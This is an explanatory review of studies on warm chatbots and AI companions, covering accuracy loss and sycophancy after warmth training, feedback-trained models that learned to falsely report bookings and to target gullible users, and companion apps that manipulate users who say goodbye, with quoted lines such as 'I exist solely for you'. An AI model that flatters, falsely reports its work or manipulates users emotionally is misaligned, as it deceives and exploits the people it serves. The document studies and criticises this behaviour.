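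They fine-tuned five models on these conversations: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama-8B and Llama-70B, Mistral-Small, and Alibaba's Qwen-32B. (The numbers give a model's size in billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.) To check that the replies had become warmer, they used a score that compares how likely the same words would be from a friend and from a stranger:

warmth = log [P(reply | "My friend said") ÷ P(reply | "The stranger said")]

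The probabilities come from GPT-2, an older model. The full score also includes other speakers, such as a mentor and an examiner. Warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so the researchers tested each model after two passes.

The score is a poor measure of empathy. When Shi and colleagues compared it with people's ratings, the more empathetic of two replies scored higher in only 31% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. However, people in the Oxford study also rated the retrained models' replies as warmer than the original models', so the training seems to have worked.

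Each model answered 1,625 questions from four sets before and after the training. TriviaQA (500 questions) covers general knowledge, TruthfulQA (500) covers common misconceptions, and MedQA (500) consists of medical exam questions, which the researchers reworded so that the user asks about a relative. Disinfo (125) covers conspiracy theories and other disinformation.

The researchers asked each question by itself and again with an added statement about the user's mood (such as "Everything's going wrong lately"), the user's relationship with the chatbot, or how much depended on the answer. They then repeated every version with a false belief added, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France. The experiment produced about 440,000 answers.

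GPT-4o graded the answers. It had instructions to accept an answer if any part of it matched the correct one, so a reply did not count as an error just for rambling. Two of the researchers also graded a sample of 235 answers. One agreed with GPT-4o on 90% of them and the other on 86%.

### How many more errors the warm models made

On unmodified questions, the warm models' error rate was on average 7.43 percentage points higher than the original models'. The increase ranged from 4.9 points on TriviaQA to 8.6 on MedQA. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, depending on the questions, so the average increase was about 60% in relative terms.

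In one strange error, the warm GPT-4o was asked which war without US participation had the most casualties. It named World War II and added that the US had played a significant role in it. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a summary for general readers with the same title as the paper, gives a more dangerous example. Most models will confirm that coughing does not prevent a heart attack, but a warm model said it was "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

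The accuracy gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and narrowed to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the chatbot. Anger, happiness and closeness made no clear difference, and neither did telling the model that the stakes were high, for example that a career depended on the answer.

When the user stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the original models'. Agreement with the user doesn't explain all of this, because the warm models also made more errors when the user stated no false belief. In an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) estimate that gap at 7.6 points, so the false belief added about 3.4.

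The paper's introduction also states that warm models were about 40% more likely, in relative terms, to affirm a false belief. When a question included a false belief but no other added statement, the five original models gave wrong answers 23.5% of the time on average, and the warm models did so 32.1% of the time.

### Where "10 to 30 points" comes from

The paper's abstract reports that error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 7.43 points. The abstract does not explain the range, but the results for each model in the earlier version of the paper show where such large gaps occur.

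| Model | Question alone | User is sad | User states a false belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| Llama-8B | 0.2 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Average | 6.8 | 11.3 | 8.6 | 14.7 |

*Extra errors after warmth training, in percentage points, across all four question sets. Source: Ibrahim and colleagues. The bottom row is a simple average, so it differs slightly from the paper's statistical estimates. The paper's 11 points for false beliefs also covers questions with other added statements.*

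The range therefore describes the worse results, not the typical one. The gap reached 10 points in about a third of the 90 combinations of model and added statements. Nearly all of these involved Mistral-Small or Qwen-32B, and the two Llama models reached 10 points only when the user was sad. GPT-4o, the most accurate of the five and the closest to what people were using at the time, mostly lost between 2 and 8 points.

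The table also shows that sadness greatly widened the gap for Qwen-32B and both Llama models, but the gap narrowed for GPT-4o and Mistral-Small. The average of 11.9 points therefore does not mean that every warm model gets worse when a user is unhappy. The original models' accuracy hardly changed when the user was sad, falling by at most 1.3 points, so in the three warm models that did get worse, the problem came from the combination of sadness and warmth training.

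### Could something other than warmth explain the errors?

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways that have nothing to do with its new style. Ibrahim and colleagues tested several such explanations.

The warm models were first tested for a general loss of capability. They did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The exception was Llama-8B, which scored 8.6 points lower on MMLU, so this small model may have lost some general capability.

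Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's training to refuse harmful requests. The warm and original models refused such requests at similar rates, so a general loss of safety training does not seem to explain the errors. Refusals could still have affected the main results, because the error rates on three of the four question sets exclude refused questions. The original Llama-70B declined to answer medical questions 633 times out of 14,000, and the warm version only 50 times. If the original declined mostly difficult questions, this would have made the warm model look slightly worse by comparison. The other models show no consistent pattern of this kind.

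Warm replies were also shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter replies tended to contain more errors. Adjusting for length reduced the gap only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

In the most informative check, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations, but with direct, concise and emotionally neutral replies. These cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the original models' to 13 below. They were lower than the warm models' error rates in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of comparisons.

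This check also addresses the possibility that GPT-4o introduced factual mistakes while rewriting the replies to be warm. According to the earlier version of Ibrahim and colleagues' paper, the cold replies were made by removing the warmth from the warm ones. Most such mistakes would have carried over into the cold replies, yet the cold models remained accurate.

Cold fine-tuning is an imperfect control. The researchers did not try it on Llama-8B or on Mistral-Small, which had the largest increase in errors on plain questions. They also had to train the cold GPT-4o more gently than the warm one because its training was unstable. Cold fine-tuning also changes a model's style, and practice at giving short, direct answers might improve accuracy. Comparing warm models with cold ones would then exaggerate the harm from warmth.

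### Warmth without any training

A developer can also make a model warmer with a system prompt, without any training. Ibrahim and colleagues used one to instruct three of the models to write like the user's closest friend. The effects were smaller and less consistent than those of fine-tuning. In the earlier version's figures, Qwen-32B's accuracy fell by 4.1 points on plain questions and by 9.3 when the user stated a false belief. Llama-70B's accuracy rose by 4.4 points on plain questions and fell, by 3.7 points, only when the user was both sad and mistaken.

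Other researchers have found that the effect of a prompt depends on the model. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) gave 13 openly available models personas that were high or low in agreeableness. The agreeable personas made some models, including Llama 3.1 8B, noticeably more sycophantic. They had little effect on others, such as GPT-OSS 20B, and in some models the more agreeable personas were less sycophantic.

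These results matter for companion apps, because a user-made character on an app like Character.AI usually gets its personality from a prompt. They suggest that a developer would have to test the particular model to find out whether a warm character is less accurate than a plain assistant.

### The objection that any fine-tuning would have done the same

Shi and colleagues object that warmth may not explain the loss of accuracy in the Oxford study. The models were trained on long conversations but tested on short factual questions, so they may have become worse at answering such questions because of the format of their training data. The study had no comparison model trained on the same conversations with their original wording, which would have helped separate the two effects.

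To make that comparison, they took 15,870 conversations from the same source and made three versions of the replies: the original wording, a warm version using the Oxford prompt, and an adaptive version whose tone depended on the subject. They then trained three small models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and a DeepSeek-R1 model of the same size) on each version.

Training on the original wording made the models much less accurate. Llama's score fell from 74% to 65% on TruthfulQA and from 39% to 25% on GSM8K. DeepSeek's fell by 27 points on GSM8K and by 14 on TriviaQA. Models trained on the warm wording were generally no less accurate than those trained on the original. On TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, the three question sets that both studies used under the same names, the average difference between the two was less than half a point across the three models.

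This is good evidence that fine-tuning on chat data can lower a small model's scores without any change of tone. The result for Mistral-Small is therefore especially hard to interpret, because it had no cold version to show the effect of the same training in another style.

### How far the objection goes

The mismatch between the training conversations and the tests does not fully explain the Oxford results. The warm and cold models learned from the same conversations, so the mismatch was much the same for both, but only the warm models became consistently less accurate. On plain questions, Qwen-32B's accuracy fell by 9.7 points in the warm version and 1.2 points in the cold version.

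Shi and colleagues also trained their models more intensively. Each model saw about five times as many conversations as the Oxford models did, even counting the Oxford models' second pass. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes a model, was twice that used for the openly available models in the Oxford study. All of Shi and colleagues' models were also small, and small models may forget more easily. Heavy general damage from training could hide a smaller effect of tone.

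The format of the tests may matter as well. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, whereas the Oxford models wrote free-form answers. A model that has to pick option A or B has little opportunity to comfort the user, soften a correction or call a conspiracy theory intriguing. The Oxford team's warm models also did well on the multiple-choice MMLU test. Warmth training may therefore leave a model's knowledge intact but change what it writes in free-form answers, such as those in conversations with companions.

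The critics also did not repeat the test with false beliefs. Their measure of sycophancy uses questions about philosophy, politics and language research. Many of these have no agreed answer, so an answer that sides with the user may be agreeable without being false.

The Oxford team's experiments with system prompts also suggest that mismatched training doesn't explain everything. Without any retraining, a warm prompt lowered Llama-8B's score from 74% to 58% on TruthfulQA and from 55% to 43% on MedQA, though part of the difference may be because the comparison prompt told the model to focus on accuracy. GPT-4o-mini lost only 1 and 2 points on the same tests. A prompt that put accuracy first and allowed warmth where appropriate did better than the comparison prompt on both tests, in both models, and also scored higher for empathy in counselling. Developers who ask only for warmth may therefore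 get a less accurate model, but warmth does not have to reduce accuracy.

### Matching the tone to the task

Shi and colleagues next tried to remove the mismatch. They assembled 4,803 examples that resembled the tests, covering mathematics, medicine, safety, mistaken users and emotional support. They trained one set of models to answer everything warmly. They trained another to adapt its tone, so that it was direct on mathematics and legal questions, firm when the user was wrong, professional on medicine and safety, and warm when giving emotional support.

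Most of the loss in accuracy disappeared, and the warm models scored within 3 points of the originals on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, even though the training data contained no questions from TriviaQA or TruthfulQA. This is the critics' best evidence that a warm model can keep its factual knowledge.

However, the model became less honest. MASK, the benchmark from which the Oxford team took its Disinfo questions, compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure, for example when a user demands an article proving that the moon landing was fake. Shi and colleagues call the resulting score belief honesty. It is high if the model's neutral answer is true and the model does not contradict it under pressure.

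| Model | Before training | Warm about everything | Adaptive tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

*Belief honesty on the MASK test, from 0 to 1, after training on data that matched the tests. Source: Shi and colleagues.*

Honesty scores fell for all three warm models, by 0.23, 0.09 and 0.13. Each adaptive model scored higher than its warm counterpart, although two still scored below their starting point. Both versions used the same user messages, so different subject matter cannot explain the gap.

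The MASK test had only 125 items, so the drop of 0.09 could easily be due to chance, while the drop of 0.23 almost certainly is not. This experiment had no version with an unchanged tone for comparison, and MASK scores also change a lot for reasons unrelated to warmth. In the earlier experiment with chat data, training Qwen3-8B on the original wording raised its score from 0.31 to 0.63.

In a further experiment, the team used reinforcement learning to reward a Qwen model mainly for empathy. Its counselling replies improved, but its scores on TriviaQA and MASK each fell by about 0.06. The result comes from one training run on one model.

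The adaptive tone had drawbacks too. Adaptive models did slightly worse than warm ones on MedQA, and two of the three did worse on TruthfulQA. They also remained very sycophantic. Llama's answers followed the user's opinion 90.4% of the time, down from 96.3%.

The researchers assigned a tone to each data source rather than to each message, which works for a mathematics problem or a message about grief. But a companion's user who writes that they are frightened and asks whether their chest pain is only anxiety needs comfort and a medical answer in the same reply. None of the adaptive models' training examples were written to combine the two.

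### Do sad users get worse answers?

EMOFACT, another test by Shi and colleagues, uses mixed messages like this one. It takes 1,664 questions from ten existing tests and adds a sentence expressing sadness, anger, happiness or desperation before or after each question, without changing the correct answer. The researchers gave the test to the original, warm and adaptive versions of the Llama and DeepSeek models.

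Scores on medical reasoning usually fell when users expressed emotion. The original Llama model did worst, falling from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred an emotional user to crisis services without answering the medical question. Such a reply lowers the score even though it may contain nothing false. The warm version of Llama, whose training included medical questions, fell only from 53% to 49%. On TriviaQA, emotion lowered scores by up to 5 points and never raised them.

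Belief honesty, by contrast, improved with emotion in all six versions, by 0.05 to 0.24. Shi and colleagues suggest that an emotional message makes a model more careful. But the improvement was larger when the emotional sentence came last, so the models may simply have responded to the user's distress and neglected the request for a misleading article. It is also rather unusual for a user to ask for propaganda and then mention despair.

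EMOFACT does not reproduce the large effect of sadness that Ibrahim and colleagues found, but it is not a close replication. Many of its questions are multiple-choice, its warm models were trained differently, and its emotional messages do not include false factual beliefs. Ibrahim and colleagues found the widest gap when a user was both sad and mistaken. This combination is probably common in conversations with companions, since people who feel low often believe untrue things about themselves, such as that nobody would miss them.

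A grader could look up the answers to the Oxford questions, which isn't possible for beliefs like these. Ibrahim and colleagues report early evidence that warm models also agree too readily when users ask for personal advice, but their main figures do not cover such requests.

### Why warmth might cost accuracy

Ibrahim and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The first is that people's writing often combines warmth with agreement, so a model that learns one also learns the other. The second is that the people who score replies during training reward warmth over correctness.

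Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta examined the second explanation in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). They used a language model to grade how far replies agreed with the user in three large collections of human ratings. In two of them, the reply that people preferred was more agreeable than the alternative more often than it was less agreeable, by margins of 10.6 and 8.6 points. In the third, the margin was only 1.5 points. The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right. Human raters therefore seem to be a weaker source of sycophancy than researchers often assume. However, when users made invalid moral claims, raters in one collection favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while those in another slightly preferred disagreement.

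Developers increasingly use a language model instead of human raters to judge replies against written criteria. The Meta team trained a small Llama model with criteria that emphasized values such as empathy and supportiveness, and compared it with models whose criteria de-emphasized them. Emphasizing these values raised inappropriate agreement by 2.95 points. The effect is modest, especially since the team had selected values that were likely to cause the problem. Emphasizing randomly chosen values sometimes raised inappropriate agreement and sometimes lowered it.

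Placing a profile of the user directly before the question had a larger effect, raising inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points across 14 models. Companions add their stored notes about the user to the prompt in much the same way, so a companion might agree inappropriately more often as its notes accumulate, even if its tone never changes.

### Have newer models solved the problem?

The models in the Oxford study date from 2024. The best comparison of old and new models is *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026), which tested whether warmth replaces useful content. Ariel and Laban wrote 230 requests for advice and collected single replies from 18 models. Raters then imagined each reply without its comforting sentences and judged whether a useful answer remained.

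In the 130 scenarios where a fact conflicted with what the user wanted, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro never failed this test, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed it 0.8% of the time. The failure rate was 17.0% for GPT-4o, 20.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, 13.9% for Llama 3.1 70B and 8.5% for Qwen 2.5 32B. The last four are among the five models that the Oxford team chose, so its results may come from a generation of models that was unusually likely to replace substance with warmth.

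Ariel and Laban also found a possible reason for the improvement by examining an open model, OLMo-2, at different stages of its training. When a user was distressed and also faced a practical obstacle, the model failed in 52.3% of cases both before and after fine-tuning on example replies. The rate fell to 13.8% only after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. The Oxford team's warmth training used example replies alone. A company that added preference training afterwards might restore some of the lost accuracy, or might reduce accuracy further if its raters preferred flattery.

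These results do not show that the newest models stay accurate when a developer makes them warm, because Ariel and Laban did not check whether the advice was correct or give the models a warm persona. A reply can also be both substantive and flattering, as when a chatbot gives a user a detailed, practical plan for a bad idea. In a smaller experiment with eight models, social pressure produced sycophantic replies in 66% to 84% of cases, but at most 7.5% of all replies given under pressure lacked useful content.

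The Oxford study also tested single questions with a sentence or two of context, and its training data came from everyday ChatGPT use. Companions hold intimate conversations that last for months. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that their estimates could therefore be too low, because more emotional training data might have a stronger effect. The estimates could also be too high, because companies use more sophisticated training and users may rarely combine a personal disclosure with a factual question. Error rates also don't measure whether people believe a warm model more readily when it is wrong.

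None of these studies made a leading 2026 model warmer and then counted its factual errors. A fairly simple experiment could do this. Researchers could train copies of a current model on warm, cold or unchanged versions of the same replies, then have each copy answer in its own words when users are sad, mistaken or both. Including the unchanged replies would address the critics' objection, and the free-text answers would show whether warmth changes what a model says even when it leaves the model's knowledge intact.

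## Do companion products have a reason to mislead their users?

Companion apps make money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, point out that all three reward a company for keeping its users longer. If false statements please users or keep them talking, a company that trains its chatbot on user approval, or judges it by time spent, may get more false statements even if it doesn't want them.

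### How approval and time spent can reward untruth

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to book a flight and the booking fails. If the chatbot reports the error, the disappointed user may press thumbs down. If it says the flight is booked, the user will probably press thumbs up, because they can't see the failure until later. A developer who trains the model on these ratings rewards the false reply, although nobody at the company decided the chatbot should lie.

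In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had a small Meta model talk to simulated users, trained it on the users' ratings, and repeated the cycle. Within a few rounds, the model was reporting bookings it had not made. In another setting, the model played a therapist and learned to encourage simulated users who asked it to approve of things like drug use or theft.

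The researchers then made only 2% of the therapist's users reward such encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and still gave the others appropriate advice. It could tell the two groups apart because each conversation came with a description of the user, which might hint that they were gullible or overdependent. A companion's stored notes about a user could contain similar clues. Paid raters are harder to exploit this way, since a model usually has no information about the person who will score its reply.

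Safeguards helped only partly. After a second language model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but began to talk users out of travelling. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change in the trained models.

No real users took part, and the researchers chose situations where honesty and approval conflict. Their experiments show that training a model on approval can teach it to deceive, but not how often this happens in commercial products.

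The effect of approval on accuracy also seems to depend on the model and the task. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write social media posts that a simulated audience preferred. The share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79% for Alibaba's Qwen model but fell from 7.78% to 5.53% for Meta's Llama. When the same models wrote election messages, disinformation rose by one or two percentage points in both. Neither task resembles a conversation with a companion.

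Measuring success by time spent in the app can have a similar result without any training. Suppose a company tests two replies to "good night", one that wishes the user a good night and one that says the chatbot will be lonely. If the second keeps people in the app longer, the company may adopt it for everyone, even though the test doesn't measure whether the chatbot can be lonely.

### A model of a chatbot that profits from engagement

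*Sweet Little Lies* (Pahuja, Guo and Syed, 2026) models a company that chooses the amount of lying that maximizes engagement. The model is based on Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory of how an informed party can influence someone who knows its strategy.

In the model, a user either needs emotional support or is well. The chatbot knows which, but the user knows only the probability *p* of needing support. The chatbot tells the user "you need support" or "you are well", and the user then engages or leaves. The company earns 1 if the user engages and nothing otherwise.

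The user's payoff depends on a number *x* between 0 and 1. A user who needs support and engages gets 1 − *x*, a user who is well and leaves gets *x*, and a user who makes the wrong choice gets nothing. Users therefore engage only if they think the probability that they need support is at least *x*, so *x* is their engagement threshold.

If *p* is below *x*, users who hear nothing from the chatbot will leave. The company's best strategy is to tell the truth to everyone who needs support and to mislead some of those who are well:

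share of well users misled = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *x*) ÷ *x*]

With 100 users, a 30% chance that each needs support, and a threshold of 50%, the formula has the chatbot mislead 43% of the users who are well. It tells all 30 users who need support that they need it, and falsely tells 30 of the other 70 the same thing. Half of the 60 people who get this message need support, which is just enough to convince all 60 to engage. If the chatbot misled one more person, the message would be wrong more often than right, and users who knew this would ignore it.

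### Do users lose nothing?

The average user in this example gets a payoff of 0.35. The average would be the same with no chatbot, because all 100 users would leave, which is the right choice for the 70 who are well. Pahuja and colleagues conclude that deception can increase engagement without reducing users' payoff.

That conclusion depends on comparing the deceptive chatbot with no chatbot. If the chatbot were honest, the 30 users who need support would believe its message and engage, and the other 70 would leave, so everyone would make the right choice. The paper instead treats a chatbot that always tells the truth as if it sent no messages, and says that nobody would engage with it.

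| What the chatbot does | Users who engage | Average payoff to users |
|---|---|---|
| Sends no messages | 0% | 0.35 |
| Always tells the truth | 30% | 0.50 |
| Misleads 43% of well users | 60% | 0.35 |
| Tells everyone they need support, and everyone believes it | 100% | 0.15 |

*Worked example with a 30% chance of needing support and a threshold of 50%.*

Compared with honesty, lying doubles engagement and leaves the average user 0.15 worse off, which is the full value of the chatbot's information to them. Compared with having no chatbot, the average is unchanged, but only because equal numbers of people gain and lose. The 30 people who need support each gain 0.5 because they now get it, and the 30 people whom the chatbot misleads each lose 0.5.

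In the last row of the table, users believe every message, so the company can tell all of them that they need support, and they end up worse off than if the chatbot did not exist. The only limit on lying in the model is that users know how often the chatbot lies and allow for it. Real users don't know this, and many companion users in the Elon University survey largely trusted what AI told them, so real users may be closer to the last row than to the one above it.

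A higher threshold protects users. If it rises from 50% to 75%, the chatbot can mislead only 14% of the well users, and engagement falls to 40%. Pahuja and colleagues' formula also implies that the chatbot can mislead a smaller share of well users when the chance of needing support is low compared with the threshold. If only 10% of users need support and the threshold is 50%, it can mislead 11% of those who are well. Yet Pahuja and colleagues suggest that misrepresentation is most pronounced when that chance is relatively low, and that regulation may matter most there.

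People who already think they probably need support will use a chatbot without being persuaded, so the company gains nothing by telling them when they are well. The chatbot can leave them mistakenly believing that they probably need support.

### What if users know something about themselves?

People usually have some idea of how they are, which Pahuja and colleagues model as a private feeling that is right with probability α. Users who feel well are harder to convince that they need support, so the chatbot has to lie less often to persuade them too. The share of well users it misleads is multiplied by (1 − α) ÷ α. At 80% accuracy, this factor is one quarter, and the share falls from 43% to 11%.

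The authors' formula for the resulting engagement contains a mistake. It gives 15%, but 30% of users truly need support and all of them engage under this strategy. The authors multiplied the whole engagement rate by the factor, which applies only to the users who are misled. The correct formula is

engagement = *p* + *p* × [(1 − *x*) ÷ *x*] × [(1 − α) ÷ α]

and it gives 37.5%. The average user's payoff under this strategy is about 0.46, not the 0.35 that the authors report.

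This is also not the company's most profitable strategy. If the chatbot sent no messages, the 38% of users who feel bad would engage because of that feeling, and users' average payoff would be 0.40. The company could do better by giving a strong warning to about a sixth of users and mild reassurance to the rest, with the messages chosen so that people who feel bad still engage. Engagement would rise to about 43%, but users' average payoff would still be 0.40, the same as if they relied on their own judgement. Self-knowledge therefore protects users, as Pahuja and colleagues argue, but a company that chose its messages this way could still keep the whole benefit of what its chatbot knows.

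The model is simpler than any real companion. Real chatbots can only guess how a user is, and a company may not know how often its own chatbot misleads people. The payoffs also leave out some harms. They include the benefit a well user loses by staying, but not the harm of believing for months that one is ill. The model shows that a company can have a motive to mislead, but determining whether real products do so requires other evidence.

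### What companions write when users say goodbye

A goodbye is a useful moment to study because the user has clearly said they want to leave. De Freitas and colleagues tested six apps, with 200 conversations per app. In each conversation, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers read the replies and marked those that used emotional manipulation to keep the user in the chat.

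| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

*Source: De Freitas and colleagues.*

The first five apps averaged 37.4%. Flourish is a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to social goals as well as profit, and it had no paid extras at the time of the study. One such app isn't enough to show that the business model made the difference, but it does show that a companion app can let users leave.

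Many of these replies were pushy but not false. The most common kind made users feel that they were leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?", which is a question. About a fifth of the manipulative replies, or 8% of all replies from the five apps, implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, as in "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" The chatbot's claim to need the user is unsupported, and its claim to exist "solely" for that user is hard to defend for a commercial product. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that Replika and Chai each have millions of active users.

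The researchers next tested whether such replies keep people chatting. They had 1,161 US adults chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye, to which Jessie gave a randomly chosen reply. After a polite farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 more messages. After "I exist solely for you", they stayed for 42 seconds and sent 0.9 more. The most effective reply, in which Jessie wanted "to say one more thing", kept people for 98 seconds and drew 3.6 more messages.

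Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing", while the other replies tended to make people angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Among 250 conversations that continued, 75% included another statement that the user was leaving, and 43% included a polite reply, so some of the extra engagement was people trying to say goodbye again. A further experiment found that the "one more thing" reply worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15. Its effect evidently does not depend on a close bond, although neither experiment could test what happens after months of attachment.

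The opportunity to respond to a goodbye is also limited. In three sets of real conversations, only 12% to 23% contained one, though the share was higher in long conversations.

### Companions that claim to need the user

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) covers longer relationships. It draws on interviews with 16 young adults in seven countries who had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot. Thirteen of them also shared parts of their chat histories.

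Several companions claimed to need reassurance. When a man using ChatGPT mentioned that he was tired of studying, it replied that it wondered whether he would "stop talking to me altogether" once his life improved. A woman said that a companion asked her repeatedly every morning whether she really loved him, and that he would not believe her when she swore she did. When another woman returned to Replika years after leaving, it told her it had missed her. A language model runs only when an app sends it text, so it probably could not have missed her in the meantime.

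A Character.AI character threatened suicide when a woman tried to end their relationship, which frightened her even though she knew it wasn't a real person. Another user had based the character on a mentally ill man in a novel, which may explain the threat better than any plan to retain customers. The connection with money was clearer on the app BIMOBIMO, where a woman said that her companion would start arguments and block her, and that winning him back used up her free messages, so she had to pay for more.

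Some companions put less pressure on users to stay. When one woman told her Replika that she wanted to go out and meet people, it agreed that this might be good for her but added that she would always have her Replika.

Chen and Hiniker conclude that these products are designed to hold on to their users. Their interviews show what the chatbots wrote and how people responded, but are weaker evidence of design because the researchers did not see how any company built or trained its product. Jealous and desperate lovers are common in fiction, so a model could have learned to imitate them from its training text. Participants also chose which excerpts to share, and some were recruited because they had posted about their relationships online. De Freitas and colleagues likewise leave open whether the chatbots' replies to goodbyes come from training for engagement, developers' instructions or something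 else.

### What Meta's rules allowed

Internal documents are better evidence of what a company has decided. The Meta rulebook that permitted the false claim about healing crystals defined what staff and contractors should accept when building and training the company's chatbots. According to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carries a second Reuters report, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rulebook.

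The rules restricted some falsehoods. Meta's assistant could write a false article about a living member of the British royal family only if it stated that the content was untrue. It could not give definitive legal, medical or financial advice in words such as "I recommend". The crystal example avoided that wording by stating how doctors "typically" treat the disease. The rule seems to have governed the wording of medical claims more than their accuracy.

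More important for companions, Horwitz found nothing in the document that barred chatbots from claiming to be real people or suggesting a meeting. Billie did both before Bue set out for New York.

Current and former employees told Horwitz that the rules reflected Meta's emphasis on engagement. Two people said chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had scolded managers for introducing companions too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on this. Zuckerberg had said in an interview that chatbots probably would not replace human relationships and would likely add to people's social lives.

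Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company had removed passages allowing romantic role-play with children, which he called erroneous and inconsistent with its policies. When the reports appeared in August 2025, Meta had not changed the provisions on false information or on romantic role-play with adults, and it declined to share the revised rules. According to the document, the permitted replies are not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". The document is therefore good evidence that Meta tolerated false statements, but not that it wanted them.

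Character.AI, which faced a lawsuit over the death of a 14-year-old user, told Horwitz that it prominently informs users that its characters are not real people and has put safeguards on their conversations with children. It declined to comment on the lawsuit.

### Commercial reasons for honesty

Manipulation can also drive customers away. De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 US adults an exchange in which a user says goodbye to an AI companion from an invented company, then asked how likely they would be to stop using the app. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average answer was 46 after a neutral reply, 70 after "I exist solely for you", and 74 after a reply in which the chatbot grabbed the user by the arm. The two manipulative replies also made people more likely to warn others about the app and to think the company should be legally liable. However, participants were stating their intentions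 about an imaginary product, and people attached to a real companion may be more forgiving.

A company's incentive to mislead users also depends on how it makes money. An app that shows advertisements earns more the longer people use it. With a flat monthly subscription, extra use adds computing costs but no immediate revenue, so the company gains only if that use makes customers less likely to cancel. If it doesn't, a chatbot that acts needy to prolong conversations could lose the company money.

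The same experiment shows that this protection is weak. After "one more thing", the reply that had kept people longest, the average intention to quit was 43, no higher than after the neutral reply. People rated it as more manipulative, but apparently not by enough to make them want to quit. A 2026 summary of the research by the HBS AI Institute adds that curiosity keeps people for less time when they perceive an intent to manipulate them.

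In an interview with Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, De Freitas similarly expects that an app with an incentive to retain users will do so unless they notice and leave. He worries most about tactics that users don't recognize. A company that loses customers only when they feel manipulated has a reason to drop a chatbot's desperate pleas to stay, but much less reason to drop its false promises that it has something interesting to say.

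## Do people believe a warm or human-like system more?

A warm manner might make a chatbot's false statements easier to believe as well as more frequent, but the evidence is mixed. People say they trust a warm chatbot slightly more than a cold one, but how competent it seems matters much more. Warmth also does not reliably make a chatbot more persuasive, although in one experiment people agreed more often with a warm chatbot's wrong answers. The problem may be more general, since people in other experiments kept following a chatbot that was always wrong unless somebody told them it was.

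### Trust, persuasion and accepting a wrong answer

Researchers measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse. Stated trust is the trust people report on a questionnaire. Persuasion is a change of opinion after a conversation, whether or not the new one is correct. Accepting a wrong answer means giving a false statement as one's own answer, which researchers can measure only with questions that have a known answer.

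*The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) found that people's stated trust in a chatbot can be a poor guide to their behaviour. In the study, 360 people each talked to one of eight chatbots about giving to charity. People rated the pessimistic chatbots as less trustworthy and less competent than the optimistic ones, but tended to donate more after talking to a pessimistic one. Trust still helped to predict who donated.

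### Competence raises trust more than warmth does

*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) measured stated trust in more than 2,000 interactions between 115 people, with an average age of 21, and a chatbot based on Google's Gemini 2.0. For 58 of these people, the researchers set the chatbot's warmth and competence separately, each at a minimal, medium or maximal level. Each of the 58 talked to the chatbot in all nine combinations and rated it on seven-point scales.

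Raising the chatbot's competence from minimal to maximal increased trust by 2.3 points. Raising its warmth from minimal to maximal increased trust by 0.6 points, with nearly all of the gain between minimal and medium. The comparison seems fair because people noticed both changes about equally, rating the chatbot 2.8 points higher on warmth and 3.0 points higher on competence. Raising warmth also made the chatbot seem more human, by 1.3 points, while raising competence had no clear effect on how human it seemed.

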